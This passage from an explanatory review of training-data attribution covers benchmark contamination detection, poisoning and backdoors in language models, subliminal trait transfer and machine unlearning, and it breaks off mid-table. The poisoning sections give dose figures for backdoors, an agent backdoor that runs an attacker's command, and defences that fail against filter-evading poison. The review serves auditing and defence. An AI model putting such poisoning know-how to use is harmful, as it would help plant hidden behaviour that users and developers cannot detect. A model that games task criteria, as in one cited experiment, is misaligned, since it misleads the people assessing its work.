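The comparison worked much better on some kinds of text. With a separate threshold for each source, it caught 52% of posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, but only 5.5% of full scientific papers. The posts are short and often formulaic, so their scores vary less. Detection also improved with more copies of a text, as the table shows for scientific papers.

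| Copies inserted | Rise in log-probability per token | Share caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

The detection rates for repeated papers are rough because each level had only about 100 pairs and the threshold depended on only one or two unseen papers. The rise in log-probability is more reliable and is nearly proportional to the number of copies.

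Banaei and colleagues also followed the documents through 24 checkpoints. A document's log-probability jumped when the model trained on it and then declined as training continued. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of 23,852 steps kept at most 21% of their peak gain, while those inserted after step 20,000 kept up to 82%. The early documents had much higher peaks because the learning rate was higher then, so early and late documents ended with nearly the same gain. Examining only the finished model would therefore miss the fading.

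### Documents that change without being in the data

The team inserted all 7,814 documents in the same run, so the 0.0221 is not a leave-one-out effect. Scientific papers that were never inserted also gained 0.042 per token, almost twice the additional gain from inserting a paper. About 90% of the inserted tokens came from scientific papers, and the model evidently became better at predicting such papers in general. An auditor who finds that a paper is more likely under one model than under another therefore can't conclude that the paper itself was in the training data.

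These side effects explain much of the difficulty with single documents. The differences between two official runs with different data orders had a standard deviation of only 0.0075 per token on unseen text, well below the average effect of one exposure. The insertion shifted the unseen partners by varying amounts, with a standard deviation of 0.0286. A comparison model that lacked only the document in question would avoid most of this variation and might identify that document quite well. But this would require training a separate model for every document, the same requirement that rules out leave-one-out retraining.

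*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that near-copies make it unclear whether a text counts as part of the training data, even with a good comparison model. Near-copies are also one reason that a model's word-for-word completion of a passage doesn't prove the passage was in the data.

### Testing a whole collection

Pooling many documents averages out much of the variation. Banaei and colleagues calculate that a test at the 5% significance level needs 13 matched pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that the model trained on a collection. The test needs 14 pairs if the comparison model was trained with a different data order, and 87 if the comparison is the checkpoint from before midtraining, which an outsider could download.

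The unseen documents have to be of the same kind as the suspected ones. When the team compared unseen StackExchange posts with 13 scientific papers that were never inserted into the training data, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Adding more papers would not fix this error, because it comes from the difference between the two kinds of text.

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black-Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for benchmarks that doesn't require matched documents. Many benchmarks are files of questions in an arbitrary order. A model that trained on the file may have memorized which question follows which, making the published order more likely than others. Without that exposure, the published order should have no such advantage. The test computes the log-probability of the whole file in its published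 order and in many random orders. If the published order is more likely than all of 99 shuffles, the p-value is 0.01, because an uncontaminated model would produce that result by chance once in 100 times. If three shuffles were more likely, the p-value would be 0.04.

The test has an exact false-positive rate, which few other detection methods can offer. Oren and colleagues report that it works on models as small as 1.4 billion parameters, with benchmarks of only 1,000 questions that appeared a few times in pretraining. They applied it to four popular public models and found little evidence of widespread contamination. However, it can detect a benchmark only if the model trained on the questions in their published order. It would miss questions that reached the training data separately or in a new order, and it can't show whether any particular question was there.

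Detection methods often fail even for whole benchmarks. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) evaluates them on 25 open models with up to 27 billion parameters, most fine-tuned to follow instructions. The methods solved 201 of 335 detection problems, or 60%.

### How reasoning training hides contamination

Training a model to reason step by step before answering, as developers now often do, can hide earlier contamination. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on general reasoning examples plus half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model. They then applied GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and training favors the better ones.

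Before reinforcement learning, LiRA distinguished the leaked questions from the others with an average AUC of 0.89, and a simple test of the model's loss reached 0.75. After a short period of GRPO on other questions, these fell to 0.80 and 0.61. After 156 steps, the tests that use no reference model were close to chance, but contaminated models still had an advantage.

| Average score on the six benchmarks | Without leaked questions | With leaked questions |
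|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 38.4% | 47.2% |
| After fine-tuning and GRPO on other questions | 40.5% | 45.6% |

More than half of the advantage survived. In the same experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it shrank only from 7.4 to 6.3 points.

Wang and colleagues trace the loss of evidence mainly to clipping, a common feature of reinforcement learning that limits how far one update can change the probability of an answer. The AUC of the loss test fell by 0.14 with clipping and by 0.02 without it. They argue that clipping lets the probability of the model's answers rise faster on questions it has not trained on, until those answers are as probable as its answers to the leaked questions.

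They also contaminated models that could already reason well. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 on the leaked questions raised its average score from 48.4% to 60.1%. Across the four models they treated this way, LiRA's average AUC was between 0.52 and 0.66. The probability of the models' answers rose about as much for questions outside the leaked half as for those in it, which suggests that the models had learned something general about the benchmark as well as memorizing particular answers.

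The apparent conflict between these results and those of Banaei and colleagues may arise because the two teams measured different things. Banaei and colleagues put both of their models through OLMo 2's full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and found that 89% of the average effect of one exposure remained. They scored the exact text of the inserted documents and compared the scores with those from a nearly identical model. Wang and colleagues scored new answers that the model wrote, because an outsider would not have the worked answers used in training. Banaei and colleagues' evidence also became less useful for single documents. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697, and the documents with the largest effects after fine-tuning were often different from those with the largest effects before it.

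### How many copies change a score

To measure the effect of contamination, researchers need to train models with and without the test questions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, using MATH, a benchmark of competition problems with written solutions. They pretrained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems. They trained a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies, so a difference between two models can't come from other leaked problems in the same run.

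A single copy lowered the loss on the test solutions. The team fitted a curve to the uncontaminated models' losses to estimate the lowest loss achievable with unlimited computing power, and nearly all the models trained with one copy had a loss below that estimate. The estimate extrapolates a long way from small models, but the team measured the drop in loss directly.

By contrast, models trained on 10 copies or fewer solved hardly any more problems than uncontaminated ones, but accuracy rose sharply at around 100 copies. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies make up roughly 2% of the largest model's training data and 20% of the smallest's. Slightly better predictions of each word are not enough to solve a problem from memory, because the model has to produce a long solution without going wrong.

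Schaeffer and colleagues remark that their result for one copy of the test set may contradict the limited success of membership inference in Hayes and colleagues' study. The two results are easier to reconcile if we treat that copy as a collection of 5,000 problems, each seen once, rather than as a single document. Averaging the loss over all the problems can reveal an effect that is too small and too variable to detect for any one of them.

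The gains also depended on the exact wording. When the team rephrased the problems or changed the numbers in them, accuracy fell to the level of uncontaminated models, at or near zero. Models this small can barely solve MATH problems, so the test might not have detected a slight improvement in real ability. Even on the original problems, whose solutions the models had memorized, raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1, which makes word choice more random, cut accuracy by a factor of up to 40 with 1,000 copies.

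Further training on new text weakened the effect of the contamination. More web text lowered the test loss of uncontaminated models but raised that of heavily contaminated ones. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems had a similar effect, lowering the test loss of models trained on fewer than 10 copies and raising it for those trained on more. A developer who saw the loss rise after this fine-tuning might mistake the model's forgetting of the test for a decline in mathematical ability.

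Godey and colleagues deliberately contaminated larger models, with 1.5 billion to 24 billion parameters, by mixing benchmark test sets into the data for the last stage of training. The models became competitive with other open models of their size, including on benchmarks that were not in that data. But even when test sets made up 75% of the data, the contaminated models outperformed the others only moderately.

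### LeakScale: exposure to a private fact

With a real benchmark, a model might answer a leaked question correctly because it has learned the subject. Singh avoided this problem in *LeakScale* by inventing tasks whose answers no model could work out. Each task asks for a short database query or Python program with one value missing, and gives four possible values and an identification key. A private list determines which value belongs to each key. A model that has not trained on the list can only guess and will be right 25% of the time.

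Singh created 2,048 families of tasks, half with database queries and half with Python programs, and randomly divided each half into two equal groups. For each model and type of task, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of added parameters that change the model's behavior. One adapter was trained on the private facts for the first group and the other on those for the second. Each family therefore has one score from an adapter trained on its fact and one from an adapter that wasn't, so comparing the two cancels out differences in difficulty between families.

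| Model and type of task | Gain on the original task | Gain after rewording | Gain after renaming the data fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database queries | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

The gains are in percentage points, and all of them are statistically distinguishable from zero. They are small, considering that each adapter trained on every fact 64 times (32 times in each of two formats) and that perfect recall would have added 75 points. This is partly because Singh scaled the adapters' changes down to between 28% and 44% of their full size and used a sampling temperature as high as 1.8 in one case.

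The study has other limits, most of which Singh acknowledges. It used only one adapter for each group, model and type of task, so the error estimates leave out training noise. Each adapter learned hundreds of facts together, which may have interfered with each other, so the gains are averages over a set of exposures and don't isolate the effect of one fact. The tasks only required choosing among four values. The exposure also happened in fine-tuning, where each fact made up a far larger share of the data than a web page does in pretraining.

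### Why rewording gave different results

Rewording removed the gains in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment but left them largely intact in Singh's, because the models had learned different things. Schaeffer's models trained on fixed passages and had to reproduce long solutions, and a reworded problem no longer matched the beginning of any passage. Singh's adapters learned to connect a key with a value. The key stayed the same in every version of the task, so rewording the text around it made little difference.

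The constant key may not be the whole explanation. In *When Benchmarks Leak*, Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) fine-tuned Mistral 7B on a general dataset and questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions whose questions have no keys. Each leaked question appeared three times. Accuracy on the leaked questions was 0.976, compared with 0.287 for a model fine-tuned on the general dataset alone. On reworded versions, the accuracies were 0.971 and 0.249. The model was more than 20 times as large as Schaeffer's largest, and it learned the questions in fine-tuning. Either difference might explain why the gains persisted on reworded questions, but none of these experiments varied them separately.

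Chai and colleagues also tested the model on TruthfulQA questions that had not leaked, and accuracy on these rose too, from 0.269 to 0.861. On MMLU, a broader benchmark of academic subjects, accuracy rose only from 0.406 to 0.475. The TruthfulQA questions may share a pattern, such as a popular but wrong answer, that the model could learn from some questions and apply to the rest. Searching the training data for an unleaked question would find nothing, even though training on the leaked ones had changed the model's answer to it.

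### Presence does not explain behavior

A training document can be detectable even if it has little effect on what the model writes. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in the training data of one of Hayes and colleagues' models, 713 were. The team then tried to get the model to reproduce them. Even the easiest one would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Training on these texts had changed the probabilities of their words enough to make them detectable, but not enough to make the model likely to write them.

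A document can also affect a model without being detectable, as the leaked questions did after reasoning training in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The signs of exposure faded much faster than the effect on the score. A developer who tries to remove a document's influence should therefore not conclude that it is gone because a membership test fails to detect the document.

Suppose an auditor suspects that a forum post taught a model to give harmful advice. A membership test would measure how training on the post changed the probability of the post's own words, not how it changed the model's advice. The developer could check the training data instead, but would learn only whether the post was there. To measure the contribution of a few hundred similar posts in a fine-tuning dataset, the developer could run an experiment like Singh's, measuring harmful advice instead of the test score.

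## Poisoned documents and the defenses against them

A poisoned document is one that someone adds to the training data to cause an unwanted behavior. Like planted test questions, poisoned documents are useful for studying influence because the experimenter knows which documents cause the behavior and can train a comparison model without them. A method that can't find or remove the responsible documents under these conditions is unlikely to do so in a real audit.

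Most of these experiments install a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, such as a certain phrase. This allows a second comparison, between the same model's behavior with the trigger and without it, when it should behave normally. Ordinary tests rarely contain the trigger, so they usually miss the backdoor.

### How many documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models trained on more clean text, and the largest saw over 20 times as much as the smallest. Each model's data also contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger. The team measured the backdoor's strength by how much the trigger raised the perplexity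 of the model's output. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably broken.

The number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the training data. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but didn't work with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model.

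Fine-tuning produced similar results. Souly and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests, and found that raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for a related backdoor, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

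These counts suggest that a small set of documents can be decisive even if each one has a leave-one-out effect near zero. This is an inference, since nobody retrained the models with just one poisoned document removed. It is strongest for the models with 500 poisoned documents. Models with 250 also had a working backdoor, so removing a random half of the 500 should leave it working, and removing one should change almost nothing. The inference is weaker for the models with 250, because the team tested no number between 100 and 250. If the effect grew evenly over that range, each document would add only about 1.3 points to a perplexity increase of 200. If it appeared suddenly, as in the earlier threshold example, most documents would add nothing.

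Further training can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and gave it a second backdoor, which switched its output from English to German. The backdoor worked almost every time at first, but its success rate slowly fell over at least 1,700 more training steps on clean text. The team didn't test whether its pretraining backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant.

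### Larger doses for a more complex behavior

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the pretraining data of models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to train them as agents that carry out tasks by issuing computer commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command. One version used a rare string as the trigger, and the other used ordinary text that might appear in a user's request. The table gives the share of prompts for which the fully trained agent produced the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts.

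| Poisoned documents | Trigger | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | rare string | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
| 250 | ordinary text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2,500 | rare string | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
| 2,500 | ordinary text | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
| 50,000 | rare string | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| about 500,000 | rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| about 500,000 | ordinary text | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |

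The largest dose was 0.1% of the pretraining text, or 500,000 documents, calculated from a smaller dose in which 50,000 documents made up 0.01% of the same corpus. Results for this dose are averages over three runs. On single attempts, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command 50.9% of the time with the ordinary trigger and 1.8% of the time with the rare one. Models trained without the poison never produced the command.

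Poisoning the training data with 250 documents, which was enough to make models write gibberish, left no working backdoor for running a specific command in any of five runs. Running a command is a more complex behavior than writing gibberish, and the backdoor also had to survive several stages of clean training. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because a model can hardly show this backdoor before it has learned the agent's conversation format. The backdoor may never have formed, or later training may have erased it.

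Each result for 50,000 documents or fewer comes from one run, and results varied widely between runs with the largest dose, half a million documents. Three 1.7-billion-parameter models trained with that dose and the ordinary trigger had success rates ranging from 24.4% to 83.5%. Variation like this could explain why the 4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with 50,000 documents than with 2,500. Because half a million documents with a known purpose can produce such different outcomes, retraining can't realistically be used to measure the average effect of one of them.

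### Filtering by content

Most defenses, apart from those that split the data among several models, try to separate the poisoned documents from the rest. A content filter assumes that poisoned documents can be recognized from their text, which is often true of crude attacks. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) confirmed that an AI judge and a check for unusual word frequencies both stopped standard kinds of poison.

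Even when the assumption holds, a filter has to catch nearly all the poisoned documents. If 2,500 of them got into the training data of a model like those of Souly and colleagues, the filter would have to catch 96% to leave only 100, the number with which the attack failed. Catching 90% would leave 250.

The assumption can also be false. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that contained no harmful responses, yet some of the models answered harmful requests when the trigger was present. They expect such examples to pass a filter that looks for harmful responses. Hu and colleagues warn that a filter would also find little to detect in their poison.

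### Looking for outliers

Outlier defenses examine the model's internal representations of its training examples. They assume that poisoned examples form a distinct group in these representations, even if they look normal to a reader. Activation clustering divides the examples of each class into two groups by their activations in the network's last hidden layer and treats the smaller group as suspicious. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which these activations vary most and flags the examples that lie farthest along it.

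In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) compared these defenses with influence-based methods on image classifiers. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, they poisoned 500 of the 50,000 training images, using three attacks that made the classifier mislabel certain test images. The table shows what share of the poisoned images each method caught and what share of the images it flagged were poisoned.

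| Method | BadNet | Frequency Trigger | Witches' Brew | Flagged images that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 88% | 88% | 97% | 1% to 4% |
| Activation clustering | 95% | 99% | 93% | about 2% |
| EK-FAC influence scores | 67% | 100% | 17% | 1% to 3% |
| Δ-Influence | 99% | 100% | 19% | 3% to 18% |

The outlier methods caught most of the poisoned images, but they also flagged many clean ones. Activation clustering flagged about 22,500 images, or 45% of the training set, to catch 99% of the Frequency Trigger images. Even removing all the flagged images might not stop the attack, which, according to Li and colleagues, fails only when nearly all of its poisoned images are gone.

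### Using influence scores to find poison

Influence-based defenses work backward from a behavior to find the training examples that promoted it. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) argues that if an attacker can add only a few examples, each must have an unusually strong influence on the output the attacker wants to change. However, the loss and gradient on a poisoned example become small once the model has learned it, so ordinary gradient-based scores rank the example too low.

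Their method, called GAS, compares only the directions of the gradients. Apart from a constant, the score of a training example z for an output q is

Σₜ ηₜ gₜ(z)·gₜ(q) / (‖gₜ(z)‖ ‖gₜ(q)‖),

where gₜ is a gradient at checkpoint t and ηₜ is the learning rate. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients gives an example with a small gradient the same chance of a high score as one with a large gradient, though it can also favor irrelevant fragments, as in Sindlinger and colleagues' tests.

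In a test on text, an attacker added 50 poisoned examples to 67,349 sentences from movie reviews. A model with 125 million parameters learned from this data to classify sentences as positive or negative. Given an output the attacker had targeted, GAS separated the poisoned examples from the others almost perfectly, while standard influence estimates did poorly. GAS can succeed even if each poisoned example has only a small leave-one-out effect, because its score measures how an example pushed the model during training, regardless of how many other examples pushed it in the same direction.

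Hammoudeh and Lowd also used the scores to find the targeted output when the defender doesn't know it. They looked for outputs with unusually many very influential training examples, since ordinary outputs have many weak influences and few strong ones. The defender chooses a number k, and the test ranks outputs by their k-th highest score. Attacks with fewer than k poisoned examples are much harder to detect, so the test would probably miss a single decisive document.

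Δ-Influence starts from one misclassified test image. It calculates the influence of every training image on that output, then repeatedly alters the test image and its label, recalculating the influences each time. Poisoned training images tend to lose influence after every alteration, while clean ones show no consistent change. When Li and colleagues retrained without the flagged images, the attack's success rate fell below 5% in all six combinations of attack and dataset. EK-FAC and activation clustering each achieved this in three of the six. When the team instead started from a known poisoned training image from the CIFAR-10 version of Witches' Brew, the method found only 8.4% of the poison and the attack still worked perfectly.

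The results for Witches' Brew show why counting the poisoned examples caught can be misleading. On CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found only 19% of them, but retraining without the flagged images ended the attack. When Li and colleagues instead removed the other 81% of the poisoned images, the attack still succeeded every time. They conclude that only a few of the poisoned images were effective. This is plausible, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the flagged set also contained roughly 2,800 clean images, and removing those may have helped end the attack.

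Tests of this approach on language models are rarer. *SCOUT* (2025) describes a defense for fine-tuned language models that classify text. The defense trains a temporary model to measure how strongly each token influences the predicted class, then discards examples with suspicious tokens before the real training run. This adds 19% to 32% to the training time. The method assumes that a trigger influences predictions consistently, which would not hold for a poisoned behavior without a recognizable trigger token.

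### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that shows no sign of it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

1. A model called the teacher receives an instruction to love cats, for example, and then continues sequences of random numbers.
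2. The researchers discard any response that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining sequences. The student starts from the same parameters as the teacher but never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favorite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

Misaligned behavior can also pass between models in this way. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that helps explain the effect. According to the theorem, a single, small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters toward the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about.

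A simplified version shows why. Suppose the student has parameters θ₀ and the teacher has θ₀ + δ, where δ is a small change that includes the trait. On any input, their outputs differ by about Jδ, where J records how the outputs change with each parameter. If the student's loss is half the squared difference between the outputs, its first training step is ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

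δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖².

A squared length can't be negative, so no input can push the student away from the teacher. But the overlap may be tiny, and a step toward the teacher doesn't guarantee that the trait will appear. The argument also requires that the teacher's parameters have changed, but in many experiments only its prompt has.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It appeared when they trained only an adapter, a method called LoRA, but disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the adapter's size and the prompt. One fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as the fine-tuning, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the original model. These results suggest that accidental transfer is less likely in ordinary training, although other experiments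 have found related effects under broader conditions.

### Whether filtering stops the transfer

Hidden transfer works through ordinary language as well as random numbers. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, had a teacher model with a favorite animal paraphrase text and kept only the faithful paraphrases. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. Removing particular words may not prevent the transfer either. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a test that excluded 55 tokens on a standard list of offensive terms from the student's training signal. All five offensive tokens under study still became 1,000 to 100,000 times as likely as before.

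In these experiments the student usually shares the teacher's starting parameters. Draganov and colleagues developed a related attack that works without shared starting parameters. Their teachers answered general requests briefly while favoring a target such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and the team removed answers that visibly favored the target. Students from other model families still picked up the preference. After training on answers from Gemma-3, Qwen3-14B named Reagan as its favorite in 96% of answers to the relevant questions, while a model trained on clean data never did.

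None of the 11 data defenses tested reliably stopped the attack, although the defenders had more information than a real developer would. An AI judge given the target and an explanation of the attack removed some answers to the UK dataset's prompts that contained British expressions such as "bin liners", but student models trained on the rest still acquired the preference. Having another model rewrite every answer didn't solve the problem. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and two other outlier methods, applied to numerical representations of the examples, also failed.

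The team also trained a classifier on labeled examples to sort answers into five groups, one clean and one for each of four targets. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so each example probably contained very little recognizable evidence of the trait. An important limitation of the main experiments is that every training example was poisoned, so a filter that removed some of them left a dataset that was still entirely poisoned. In tests with mixed data, the percentage of poisoned examples mattered more than their number. For example, 2,000 in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000.

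Influence scores don't depend on what a document says, but they have had mixed results on this problem. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested them on three language models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, using three animals for each. They ranked the number sequences by their influence on answers that named the animal, then trained students on different parts of the ranking. For Qwen2.5-3B and dogs, the top 30% of sequences produced the full effect. The ranking worked less well for elephants, and for OLMo-3-7B the scores were no better than chance for two of the three animals.

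Ranking individual tokens usually worked better than ranking whole sequences. In the Qwen experiment with dogs, training on only the top 10% of tokens had the same effect as training on all of them, which suggests that the relevant evidence is a few tokens scattered across many documents. An even better method finds the tokens on which teachers with different preferences disagree, but a defender would need those other teachers and often wouldn't know which preferences to give them.

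Egan and colleagues look for the hidden trait in the model's parameters instead of ranking documents. They fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and compare how its parameters change. Changes related to the tasks should vary between datasets, while the hidden trait should change the parameters in much the same way each time. If Δ̄ is the average change and S is the matrix that describes how the changes vary, the method estimates the direction of the trait as S⁻¹Δ̄. Dividing by the variation reduces the contribution of the tasks. In tests on animal preferences, the team could then exaggerate the trait to see what it was, or suppress it with almost no loss of performance on the tasks. The method requires several datasets from the same teacher, and it can show that the teacher passed on a trait but not which documents carried it.

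### When clean data activates the poison

A poisoned document's effect can depend on clean documents elsewhere in the dataset, so even a perfect reading of every poisoned document could lead to the wrong conclusion about what they do to a model. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 number sequences from a teacher model instructed to answer in German. The prompts for these sequences all contained the name Michael. The student never answered in German, even when a test prompt mentioned Michael. The team then trained a new student on the same 5,000 sequences plus 100,000 clean ones for other users. This student answered in German on 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

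The extra training time doesn't explain the result, since training for as many steps on the poisoned sequences alone produced no German. Training on 20 times as many poisoned sequences, again without clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of answers.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. Suppose the model predicts the trait as a + b, where a is the contribution of the number task and b is the contribution of the name. The poisoned examples always contain both, so they show only that a + b should be 1. The model tends to attribute the trait to the task, so it produces no German in response to an ordinary question from Michael. The clean examples contain the task without the trait, which pushes a toward 0 and b toward 1, so the name alone becomes enough to produce German.

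The backdoor disappears if we remove either the poisoned or the clean sequences, so by the test of removal, the clean data are as much a cause as the poison. In contrast, when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, their backdoor weakened. Clean data can support or weaken a backdoor, depending on whether they help the model distinguish the trigger from its surroundings.

The effect also occurs with misaligned behavior. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on 970 examples of an assistant gaming the criteria for its tasks, all with a special system prompt. With that prompt, the model gave misaligned replies to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, about as often as before training. When they replaced 80% of the examples with normal answers under an ordinary prompt, the rate under the special prompt rose to 15.7%. Auditors who tested the suspicious examples without the normal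 ones would have found almost no harm.

An auditor or filter that evaluates training documents one at a time can therefore miss the cause of a misaligned behavior, because the number sequences and normal answers in these experiments would look harmless on their own. It would be more useful to record which model or other source produced each batch of data, check that model for unwanted traits, and compare models trained on the whole mixture with models trained on all but one source.

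## Machine unlearning: removing a document's influence after training

A developer who knows which documents caused a behavior can remove their influence by retraining without them, but retraining a large model is too expensive. Machine unlearning, which Cao and Yang proposed in 2015, is meant to achieve the same result by changing the trained model directly. Much of the early interest came from European privacy law, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Researchers now also try to make models unlearn copyrighted text, dangerous knowledge and poisoned data.

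### The retrained reference

*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "unlearning", sets out the formal definition. Let D be the training data and F the forget set, which contains the documents whose influence we want to remove. The remaining data are R. An unlearning method takes the trained model and F and produces new parameters θ′. The retrained reference, θ_R, is a model trained from scratch on R alone. Because training is random, the definition compares distributions of models:

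Dist(P(θ′), P(θ_R)) ≤ τ.

P is the distribution of models that each procedure could produce, Dist is a chosen measure of the distance between distributions, and τ is the tolerance. Unlearning is exact if the two distributions are identical. Exact unlearning is infeasible for most large models, except those designed so that a developer can retrain only the part that was trained on the document. Approximate unlearning allows some distance, measured either between the models' parameters or only between their outputs on a set of prompts.

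In the model that guesses the mean of 2, 4, 6 and 8, unlearning the 8 requires moving the guess from 5 to 4. A guess of 3 would be as wrong as a guess of 5, even though it is farther from the 8.

When the forget set is a single document in a large corpus, a method that does nothing can pass as approximate unlearning, because the document's leave-one-out effect may be smaller than the tolerance. A developer could also unlearn one of 500 poisoned documents perfectly and still have a working backdoor. Most unlearning experiments therefore use forget sets large enough to change the model's behavior.

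### Raising the loss on the forget set

Most methods continue training the model with a different loss. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, give the general form as

λ_f L_forget(θ) + λ_r L_retain(θ),

sometimes with a penalty for moving far from the original parameters. L_retain is the ordinary loss on other data, and the two λs set the balance. In gradient ascent, the simplest method, L_forget is the ordinary loss on the forget set with its sign reversed, so each step makes the forget documents less probable.

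Gradient ascent on the 8, with steps of one tenth of the gradient, moves the guess from 5 to 4.4, then 3.68, then 2.82. It passes the correct value of 4 and never settles, because the loss on the 8 can grow without limit. Adding the average loss on 2, 4 and 6 can stop the drift, but the guess still settles at the wrong value, such as 3.56 when the forget term has a tenth of the weight of the retain term. This happens because gradient ascent pushes the guess away from the 8, while retraining leaves the 8 out.

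In a language model, the same lack of a limit can destroy the ability to write coherent text. Negative preference optimization (NPO) reduces this risk by treating the forget documents as examples of bad answers. Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, write its loss for an answer y to a prompt x as

(2/β) log(1 + r^β),

where r is the probability the model now gives y divided by the probability it gave y before unlearning, and β is a positive constant. This loss can't fall below zero. If β is 1, the push on an answer is as strong as in gradient ascent at the start, but only 18% as strong once the answer's probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value. Two related methods make different comparisons. One trains the model to prefer a reply such as "I don't know" to the original answer, and SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model and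 adjusts for the length of the answer.

Influence functions suggest a more direct update, which is to make the parameter change they predict for a removal:

θ′ = θ* + (1/N) H⁻¹ Σ ∇L(z, θ*),

where the sum runs over the documents z in the forget set. For the 8, this moves the guess from 5 to 4.25. If we replace N times H with the total curvature of the loss on the three remaining numbers, the update gives exactly 4. In a neural network, however, this update has the same errors as the influence scores.

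### Scores on TOFU

To test a method against the definition, researchers need a reference model retrained without the forget set. This is practical if the model learned the forget set in a short fine-tuning stage, since they only have to repeat that stage. TOFU, a benchmark that Maini and colleagues introduced in 2024, works this way. It consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 fictional authors, 20 for each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. The reference is the same base model fine-tuned on only the remaining authors.

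TOFU reports two main scores, forget quality and model utility. For each question in the forget set, researchers compute the ratio of the probability the model assigns to false answers to the probability it assigns to a correct one. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with the distribution in the reference model. A high value means that the test doesn't detect a difference between the two models. Model utility combines nine scores on questions about the remaining authors, real authors and general facts.

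*Unlearning What Matters* (Wu and Zhou, 2026) reports results for unlearning 20 authors. The table gives the logarithm of forget quality, so values closer to zero are better.

| Method | Forget quality, Llama-2-7B | Utility, Llama-2-7B | Forget quality, Qwen-3-8B | Utility, Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
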